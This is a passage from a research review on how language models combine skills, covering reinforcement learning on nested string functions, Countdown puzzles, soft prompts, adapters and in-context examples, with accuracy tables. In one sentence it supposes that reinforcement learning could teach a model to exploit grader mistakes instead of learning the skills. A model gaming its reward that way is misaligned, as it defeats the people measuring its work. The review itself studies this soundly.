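| Training after learning single functions | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
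| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% | 15% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model needs both reinforcement learning and practice at combining functions. But they tested only one kind of next-token training, rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns from its own correct answers. Some of those answers may contain faulty reasoning. If the outer function removes vowels from a string that has none, a model that skips that function still gets the right answer, and rejection fine-tuning would train it to skip the function again. Training on better texts can work, as Zhao and colleagues showed when they fine-tuned small models on GPT-4's combinations of writing skills.

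The type of mistake also changed. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting altogether. Afterwards none did, and the most common failure, at 55%, was a mistake in applying a single function.

Accuracy still fell faster with depth than it would if errors on each function were independent. A success rate of 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four, but the actual rates were 27% and 15%. Later steps may be harder because functions that double or repeat letters make the strings longer, or the model may lose track of deeper nestings.

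### What the reward has to require

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but hardly improved accuracy on combinations. On single-function problems, a model that stops after one function earns the full reward, so the training does not reinforce continuing.

This may explain an earlier result in mathematics from *OMEGA*, where models trained by reinforcement learning on two separate skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each but usually failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

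Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice with strings helps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target using given numbers. For example, the player can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model that had practised pairs of string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

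Yuan and colleagues call what transferred a meta-skill of composition, but it could be something simpler, such as a tendency to continue after the first step. A nested string problem states which operations to apply and in what order, while in Countdown the model has to find them.

### Expression shapes in Countdown

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) object in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that Yuan and colleagues treat composition as applying one skill after another, when a longer chain may only require a model to repeat a familiar procedure more times. To separate the effect of length from that of new structure, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on Countdown puzzles, using only reinforcement learning.

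They represent each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations and treat the ability to produce each branch as a skill. Replacing the numbers with letters turns 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3 into the pattern A × B ÷ C + D. Expressions that differ only in the order of an addition, such as (A + B) + C and C + (A + B), count as one pattern.

The models trained on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. Park and colleagues then tested them on longer puzzles, allowing 32 attempts at each. The models found at least one correct solution to 68 to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45% of puzzles with six.

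To test new structure, the researchers kept the length the same but removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D, from the training puzzles. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns, starting with the three-number one. Before training, it could write them but rarely did so for puzzles that they would solve, even with 512 times the training budget. It therefore seems to have learned mainly when to use them.

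By this standard, the success of Yuan and colleagues on deeper nestings is partly success on longer problems. Their 64% on unseen pairs is not, because those problems differed from the practice problems only in their functions. Every problem still had the form f(g(x)), so none was longer.

Some expression shapes stayed harder than others. For each shape, the table gives the share of the models' four-number expressions that were correct. The examples are invented.

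| Shape | Example | Subtraction last, 1.5B | Subtraction last, 7B | Division last, 1.5B | Division last, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (7 + 5) ÷ (6 − 4) = 6 | 92% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | (5 × 4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 3 | 81% | 84% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 | 73% | 86% | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the trouble with right-heavy expressions to a "lookahead bottleneck", in which a model must plan ahead because it has to write "8 ÷" before the complicated part in brackets. This explanation fits the smallest model's results well, but in the two larger models, left-heavy and right-heavy expressions differed by no more than 3 points, and the 7B model did slightly better on right-heavy subtraction. Balanced expressions have a more consistent advantage. They have two levels of calculation instead of three, so depth may matter more than direction.

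These differences don't simply reflect how often each pattern appeared in training. The usual way of generating puzzles can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one, so the easy pattern appears far more often. Park and colleagues instead chose a pattern first, then found numbers to fit it, which made the patterns almost equally common.

They also looked at mathematical proofs that split into two subtasks. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of the examples used to fine-tune one theorem-proving model, but 29% of the proofs it wrote for the same problems after reinforcement learning. This suggests a similar preference outside Countdown, though they could not test the model from just before reinforcement learning.

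### Operations and routes

Combining skills also requires passing the right result to the right step. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, call this routing and distinguish it from skills such as reversing a string. They extended the string task so that a step could reuse earlier results. Suppose step 1 reverses "ab" to give "ba", and step 2 doubles each letter to give "bbaa". One route sends only "ba" to step 3, while another joins "ba" and "bbaa" and sends "babbaa".

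Kong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on written solutions to three-step problems, then used reinforcement learning on problems of the same length. The model never practised a function alone, yet after reinforcement learning its accuracy on single functions was 43.7 points higher than after fine-tuning only. In contrast, networks learning sparse parity failed to learn a composite task without practising its components. The model may have been able to learn individual functions from three-step problems because the written solutions include every intermediate string.

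In another experiment, they started from one fine-tuned model and varied the reinforcement learning. They tested it on unseen four-step combinations.

| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| On single steps | 14.8% |
| On three-step problems | 42.6% |

When they left eight functions out of reinforcement learning, practising combinations that contained those functions restored performance on longer problems, but practising the functions alone did not. The same was true of routes. The model generalised best when fine-tuning covered every function and reinforcement learning used different combinations. When fine-tuning omitted four functions, final accuracy on unseen three-step problems was 36% instead of 55%, even though reinforcement learning included those functions.

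Kong and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of written solutions. If a function always appears alongside the same other functions, a model can reproduce the whole solution without learning which part does what. During reinforcement learning, the model tries variations and is rewarded for those that work. Kong and colleagues prove that this can reveal the underlying modules under certain conditions. One condition is that the model sometimes produces the useful variation by itself.

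These modules are variables in a mathematical description of how solutions arise. Kong and colleagues did not look for matching parts inside the network, so their experiments show that the model reuses skills in its answers but do not show that those skills are separable inside it.

### Why writing the steps helps

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, did examine a network's internal workings. They trained an eight-layer Transformer on artificial facts about 2,000 entities, and the skill it had to learn was chaining two lookups. For example, suppose Ada works for Acme and Acme is based in Leeds. When asked where Ada's employer is based, one version of the model had to answer "Leeds" immediately, while another had to write "Acme" first.

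The hardest test required the model to chain facts it had only seen separately. Without the written step, the model never learned to do this, even after millions of training steps, though it eventually learned to answer new questions about facts it had practised chaining. With the written step, it answered those new questions almost perfectly within about 4,000 training steps and improved substantially on the hardest test.

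Yao and colleagues used patching and decoded the activations at each layer to find out why. Without the written step, the model identifies the intermediate entity, here Acme, at layer 5, which leaves only the later layers for the second lookup. With the written step, it identifies Acme at layer 3 for familiar kinds of combination and at layer 5 for new ones, then writes it down. The written word goes back in at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers to look up where Acme is based, and this lookup no longer depends on Ada or her job.

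Writing out intermediate results therefore lets a model reuse the same weights for each step. The string models also do this, so they may not need one internal circuit that applies several functions at once. This could also explain why next-token training worked for Yao and colleagues, since their examples always showed the intermediate step. Errors in the second step had little effect on training when fewer than 20% were wrong, but errors in both steps did much more harm.

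### One adder for numbers and variables

A model can also reuse a part without writing anything down. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer Transformer on problems such as

c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?

The answer is 36. Sums wrap around at 59, as hours do at 12, so 50 + 19 gives 10. The model has to look up the value of b and then add. It could use one mechanism for adding plain numbers and another for adding variables, or it could look up the variable's value and pass it to the same adder it uses for plain numbers.

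The training data excluded about 30% of the possible sums in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. Some variables also appeared on only one side of the plus sign during training. The model correctly answered 99.4% of the missing sums and 99.6% of the problems that put those variables on the other side.

The first attention layer links each number to its variable, and the second fetches the two numbers to be added. A feed-forward block then adds them. Just before this block, the activation for 3 + 4 pointed in almost the same direction as the activation for a sum of two variables with those values. When Exoo and colleagues fed pairs of fetched numbers directly into the block, without the rest of the problem, it gave the right sum for 99.94% of all pairs. The model therefore uses the same block to add numbers whether they are written out or given as variables.

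This is some of the clearest internal evidence of reuse, but the model's design encouraged reuse. Exoo and colleagues had removed the feed-forward block from the first layer because the task didn't need it, which left only one block that could add. A large model has dozens of these blocks and might learn several adders.

The network first learned to add plain numbers, then to look up variables, and finally to look up variables in positions where they hadn't appeared during training. It learned to handle the combined task, adding any two variables, only when training included at least one such sum for every five sums of plain numbers.

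### A new skill or a stronger one

Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning taught their model something new. Their main evidence comes from giving the models many attempts at each problem. On five-function problems, the trained model led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should have caught up with more attempts, because even a solution with a 1 in 1,000 chance would appear at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

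But training could also have produced a large gain on hard problems by strengthening one weak tendency. Suppose the model moves on to the next function only 10% of the time and makes no other mistakes. On each attempt, it would finish a five-function problem with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so it would usually fail even with 1,024 attempts. If training raised the 10% to 90%, it would succeed on 66% of attempts.

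The model probably had such a tendency already. The problems look like Python code, and Llama's pretraining data must have included many nested function calls. Yuan and colleagues then trained it on 116,000 solutions that each ended after one function, which may have taught it to stop there. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions could have partly undone that.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result they describe as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. They taught a 1.5-billion-weight model arithmetic that wraps around at 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. Combined problems used the answer to one part in the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on problems with three to five parts if fine-tuning had included two-part problems, but not at all if fine-tuning had included only separate problems.

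Two design differences could explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues started with two functions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three or more parts. Answers are also easier to guess in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task, which has only 11 possible answers, than in Yuan and colleagues' task, where the answer is a string such as "hHtTkK". A random guess among 11 answers is right one time in 11, and the reward then reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before it.

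Another of their experiments favours the view that reinforcement learning selects among existing methods. In some problems, a model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others, the unknown starting number. It could work through the operations forwards or backwards.

| Methods taught in fine-tuning | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
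| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods learned to choose the suitable one for each problem. The other two improved, if at all, only on problems that suited the one method each could use, and neither learned the other method.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided the uncertainty about pretraining by training a model from scratch on chains of symbol-rewriting steps. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve new problems that it had rarely solved before even when given many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on, but its gains then levelled off. The model had already seen chains of steps during pretraining, so it didn't have to learn chaining from nothing either.

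The evidence therefore favours the view that reinforcement learning strengthens an existing tendency to combine skills. It can turn occasional success into a reliable procedure that works for skills the model has never practised together, but none of these experiments shows it creating that procedure in a model with no tendency to combine steps. The difference between strengthening and creating may be small in practice because, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out, a model can learn a task through training even if it has never produced a complete solution, provided it has the necessary parts.

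### From strings to irony

A string function has an exact definition, and the problem includes instructions for when to apply it. Doubling the letters of a string doesn't change what it means to remove vowels. Metaphor and irony have no exact definitions, and they can change each other's meaning when they are used in the same sentence.

Rewards are also harder to assign. A program can check "hHtTkK", but deciding whether a sentence is ironic takes a person or another model. Skill-Mix's graders sometimes credited text with skills it didn't show, and reinforcement learning could teach a model to exploit these mistakes instead of combining the skills.

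The distinction between skills and routing may still be useful. In the traffic story, a model has to infer that Luca knows about the delay and use that to interpret "Great, we'll be early". It might correctly say what Luca believes but still take his remark literally because it failed to use what it had inferred.

Researchers could collect stories on which a model makes this mistake. They could then reward one copy of the model for interpreting the remarks in these stories, and another for answering separate questions about beliefs and literal meanings. Both copies would then be tested on unfamiliar situations. If the string results also hold for irony, only the first copy should get much better at recognising it.

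## Skills supplied separately, as learned prompts or worked examples

Reinforcement learning on combined string functions changed weights that all the functions share. Researchers can instead leave the weights unchanged and supply each skill as a separate input. These inputs are separate by design, but whether the model can use two of them together is an open question.

### A new word for each skill

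*Skill Neologisms* stores each skill in a soft prompt of 20 learned vectors that works like a new word in the model's vocabulary. A test of ordinary words motivated the idea. The researchers gave four open models three examples of XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ, and asked them to continue. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy more than adding a description of the rule. Adding "XNOR", which names the opposite operation and is about 15 times rarer in print, did not help. A common word may therefore come to select a procedure, much as a function vector does.

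To create such words, the researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits and adding 1 to each. They then froze the model and taught it two new skills by training only the vectors. SHIFT moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. INV-POL turns even digits into 1 and odd digits into 0, so 472 becomes 101. In each training example, the 20 vectors took the place of the skill's name, next to up to two operations that the model already knew.

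The researchers left one known operation at a time out of this training, then asked the model to combine that operation with the new skill. The table gives average accuracy on these pairs.

| Operations per training example | INV-POL and the omitted operation | SHIFT and the omitted operation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 46% |
| Up to two | 60% | 72% |
| Up to three | 85% | 72% |

Training on combinations thus helped the model with combinations left out of training, but accuracy varied widely between them. After training with up to three operations, the model combined SHIFT with adding 1 in 92% of cases, but with sorting in descending order in only 46%. Prompts of more than 20 vectors lowered accuracy with the omitted operation, although accuracy with the practised ones stayed nearly perfect. Longer prompts may have more room to store particular combinations.

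The researchers then put SHIFT and INV-POL, which had been trained separately, into one prompt. The model did clearly better than when it had to infer both skills from 10 to 100 examples of each.

They also trained a word for each of two Skill-Mix skills, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, in Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 wrote 300 training texts for each skill and graded the results. On 50 requests for both skills, each word alone helped mainly with its own skill, while the two words together gave high accuracy on both. Unlike the digit operations, however, the two arguments can appear in the same text without interacting.

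### One call or two

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) applied the same method to six digit skills in four models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The skills were shifting left, shifting right, swapping neighbouring digits, taking each digit's remainder after division by 3, replacing each digit d with 9 − d, and inverted polarity (the INV-POL operation). The researchers trained each skill three times on different samples, only alongside operations the model already knew.

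Shifting left and then swapping neighbours, for example, gives

26647378 → 66473782 → 66747328.

With one call, the prompt contains both soft prompts and the original string, and the model has to write 66747328 immediately. With two calls, the model first writes 66473782, and a program then puts that string in a new prompt with only the soft prompt for the second skill.

The researchers also trained six skills for editing short records of a name, a city and a total. Three change the name, for instance by capitalising the surname, and three change the total. Order can matter here too, since adding 5 to a total of 40 and then doubling it gives 90, while doubling first gives 85.

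| Task | Model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The digit figures are averages over 27 ordered pairs of skills, and the record figures cover only pairs in which each skill worked at least 90% of the time when used alone. The 88.2% figure is low because one skill failed in one of the three training runs, and without that run it is 98.1%.

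The models could therefore perform each skill and apply the second to the first one's output. But with two calls instead of one, the model does more computation, writes out the intermediate result, and never has both soft prompts in the same context. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

The mistakes don't suggest a single cause either. On digits, most wrong answers didn't match the result of applying either skill alone. On records, the models usually made the first edit (60 to 72% of outputs) but left out the second (present in only 10 to 30%).

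### Position, length and size

The second soft prompt may do harm merely by pushing the first one further from the digits. To test this, the researchers used one skill at a time and numbered the positions as if 20 extra tokens stood between it and its input, without adding any tokens. In 63 of 66 cases, the skill's effect on the output almost disappeared. These skills were evidently fragile even when used alone, although ordinary prompts never contain such a gap in position numbers.

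The researchers then retrained the skills to work despite distance and clutter by inserting random vectors or repetitions of the word "the" into half the training inputs, but pairs of skills still mostly failed. In Gemma, 15 of the 18 retrained skills still worked across the empty gap, yet the median accuracy on pairs was 0%. In the smallest Qwen model, all 18 still worked when 20 random vectors followed them, but median accuracy on pairs was only 0.3%.

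The learned vectors might also have drowned out the first skill because they were typically about six times as long as the random ones. To test this, the researchers replaced the second skill with random vectors of the same number and lengths. In the two smaller Qwen models, the first skill's effect survived the random vectors but not the learned ones in 25 and 23 of the 27 pairs. Something about the learned vectors besides their number and length must therefore cause the interference in these models. The evidence is weaker for Gemma and the 7B model, where only 9 and 12 pairs showed this pattern, mostly because the random vectors were themselves harmful.

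Activation patching did not reveal a common point of failure. In the three smaller models, copying activations from a run in which the first skill worked raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 failing cases. But the best place to patch varied from case to case, and some of the copied activations came from runs whose answers largely determined the correct answer.

### Two versions of the same skill

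The digit skills did combine with the known operations that had appeared next to them in training. In all four models, median accuracy in one call was 100% for both orders. Either this familiarity helps, or a learned soft prompt combines more easily with an operation stored in the model's weights than with another soft prompt.

To compare these explanations, the researchers trained a soft prompt to reverse a string, which Qwen2.5-1.5B could already do on command. When the built-in command followed one of the six skills, that skill's effect appeared in at least 97% of outputs. When the learned version followed instead, the effect appeared in less than 20% of outputs in 16 of 18 cases. The learned version had never appeared with the six skills, so this result fits both explanations. But the learned version combined almost perfectly with adding 1, a built-in operation left out of its training,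 so having appeared together in training is not always necessary.

Next, the researchers retrained each skill alongside fixed soft prompts for some of the others. They then tested it with those same prompts, with newly trained prompts for the same operations, and with operations it had not been paired with during training. The table gives median accuracy on pairs.

| Partner | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
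|---|---|---|
| The soft prompt used in training | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| A new version of the same operation | 12.7% | 0.5% |
| An operation not used in training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every new version scored at least 90% when used alone. All versions started from the same vectors and differed only in the examples sampled for training, but most could not replace one another. The retrained skills had adapted more to particular vectors than to the operations those vectors performed.

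The researchers chose the replacement test after seeing earlier results and ran it on only two small models. Still, the drop is too large to dismiss as a minor difference in quality between versions. Testing each skill alone can't detect this kind of incompatibility.

### Why pooled orders looked better

*Skill Neologisms* reported success with the same method, but it combined only SHIFT and INV-POL, which give the same answer in either order. From 472, shifting first gives 247 and then 110, while inverting first gives 101 and then 110. The paper also averaged accuracy over both orders, so a single figure could combine an order that works with one that fails.

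*When Skills Fail to Compose* reports that the published accuracy falls from about 57% on two-digit strings to 21% on eight-digit ones, averaging about 33%. The paper's rerun gave similar results when the orders were pooled, but accuracy differed greatly between the orders.

| Training run | Both orders pooled | SHIFT first | INV-POL first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4% | 13.6% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 13.6% | 44.0% |
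| 3 | 48.0% | 12.5% | 86.1% |

Accuracy also depended on which skills were combined. In the wider test, INV-POL followed by a right shift was the most accurate of the 27 ordered pairs in every Qwen model, and the original experiment happened to include that pair. The two papers' digit results are therefore compatible, but the first paper's results are a poor guide to how often separately trained skills combine. The newer study did not repeat the Skill-Mix test.

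### Repairing a pair

Training one of a failed pair's soft prompts on examples of the combination can repair the pair, but it may ruin that prompt's original skill. With eight examples, the edited prompt's median accuracy on its original task fell to between 1% and 23%. Mixing in examples of the original task kept the median at 89% or higher.

Repairs to pairs of skills also transferred poorly to new pairs. In one set of skills on the smallest Qwen model, training the second skill on 256 examples of each pair raised accuracy on those pairs to 90.4%. On pairs whose first skill was left out of this training, accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 10.4%. Practice on combinations transferred much better in experiments by Zhao and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, but those experiments changed the model's own weights.

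A learned connector between soft prompts can work for other kinds of behaviour. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained separate vectors for requirements such as "answer in Spanish" and "use 10 to 50 words". They then froze these vectors and trained another, meaning "and", on pairs of them. The "and" vector also worked for new pairs, for requirements left out of its training and for three requirements at once. In the digit task, by contrast, a connector shared by all the training pairs reached at most 72.4% on those pairs and 9.0% with a new first skill. The difference may arise because an answer can be short and in Spanish at the same time, so no intermediate result has to pass from one requirement to the other.

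Researchers also store skills as adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should not expect adding or averaging separately trained adapters to let a model chain skills. Merging can help when the adapters overlap. *LatentSkill* (2026) combined adapters for two household skills, including their shared components only once, and the model completed 25 of 31 simulated tasks instead of 21. When the whole adapters were merged, it completed 20.

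Using adapters one after another avoids merging them, much as making two calls does. Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, trained one adapter to translate data into an invented format and another to program in an invented language. Switching between them by a fixed rule solved 8 of 50 tasks that needed both skills, close to the 11 expected from the success rates on each skill. A single adapter trained on both skills solved none, although it was better at each skill alone.

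### Written instructions

Soft prompts are an unusual way to instruct a model, so *When Skills Fail to Compose* also described each record edit in a short document with a procedure and two worked examples. When the 7B model had to make edits to different fields in one call, its accuracy averaged 91.7% with these documents and 1.2% with soft prompts. Removing the worked examples lowered accuracy to 49.1%, partly because the model also became worse at the individual edits.

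Documents helped much less when both edits changed the total, so the second edit depended on the first one's result. Accuracy was on average 63 points lower when both edits were made in one call than when they were made in two. Irrelevant documents also lowered accuracy, which fell to between 41% and 62% on edits to different fields when the prompt included all six documents instead of the two needed.

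### Learning the parts from examples

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, supplied skills only through worked examples. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on nine combined tasks, such as putting a verb in the past tense and capitalising it. Arbitrary symbols marked the operations. In one task, an asterisk meant "give the opposites" and a hash sign meant "swap the words":

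- \* Dry Lie → Wet Stand
- Sad Less # → Less Sad
- \* Eager Proud # → Humble Listless

The model then had to turn "\* Rich Humble #" into "Proud Poor". Each prompt mixed examples of the two simple tasks with up to ten examples of the combined task, in random order.

Accuracy improved with more examples of the combined task but usually fell with more examples of the simple tasks. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. As examples of opposites became more common, models more often made the mistake of giving the opposites without swapping them. They seemed to match the query to one of the tasks in the prompt instead of using the simple examples to work out the parts of the combined task.

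The models relied largely on the symbols for this matching. When Liu and colleagues gave the combined task unrelated symbols, extra examples of the simple tasks had little effect.

Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help. For "\* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" but then answered "Respect Grow" instead of "Disrespect Shrink". In the second step, it replaced the words with their opposites again as well as swapping them, when only the swap remained. The model had to apply each operation at the right step as well as be able to perform it, a problem similar to what Kong and colleagues call routing.

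Labelling steps could reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If each of T steps could be any of H operations, there are Hᵀ possible combined tasks, and the number of examples needed to identify the right one from complete examples alone grows roughly with log(Hᵀ) = T log H. If each example is labelled with its step, a learner can identify the steps separately, and the number of examples needed for each step grows only with log H + log T. These rates are for an ideal learner, and a language model may not achieve them.

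Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote every example as part of the full sequence. The opposites example became "Step1: \* Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???", and the swapping example had question marks at step 1. The table gives average accuracy for five of the models, with 30 examples of each simple task and two of the combined task.

| Model | Answers only | Intermediate step shown | Steps labelled |
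|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Labelled steps gave the best result in 10 of the 12 models. Labels that named only the task each example came from also raised accuracy, but extra simple examples still lowered it. Step labels added little for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the newer models, once the intermediate results were provided. The study included no leading models, which may handle unlabelled examples better.

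### Added skills and pretrained skills

A model's original skills can combine even when soft prompts fail to. The three Qwen models in the digit experiments combined two different built-in operations correctly on 89 to 100% of strings with six or eight digits. They had learned those operations in one set of weights, from data that included combinations. Pretraining is similar, because predicting ordinary text often requires several skills at once, and each update can adjust them to one another. Training a soft prompt alone doesn't adjust it to other soft prompts.

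A model that performs each of two skills almost perfectly may still fail to combine them. This doesn't contradict Arora and Goyal's theory, which assumes low loss on texts that need many skills, not success on each skill alone.
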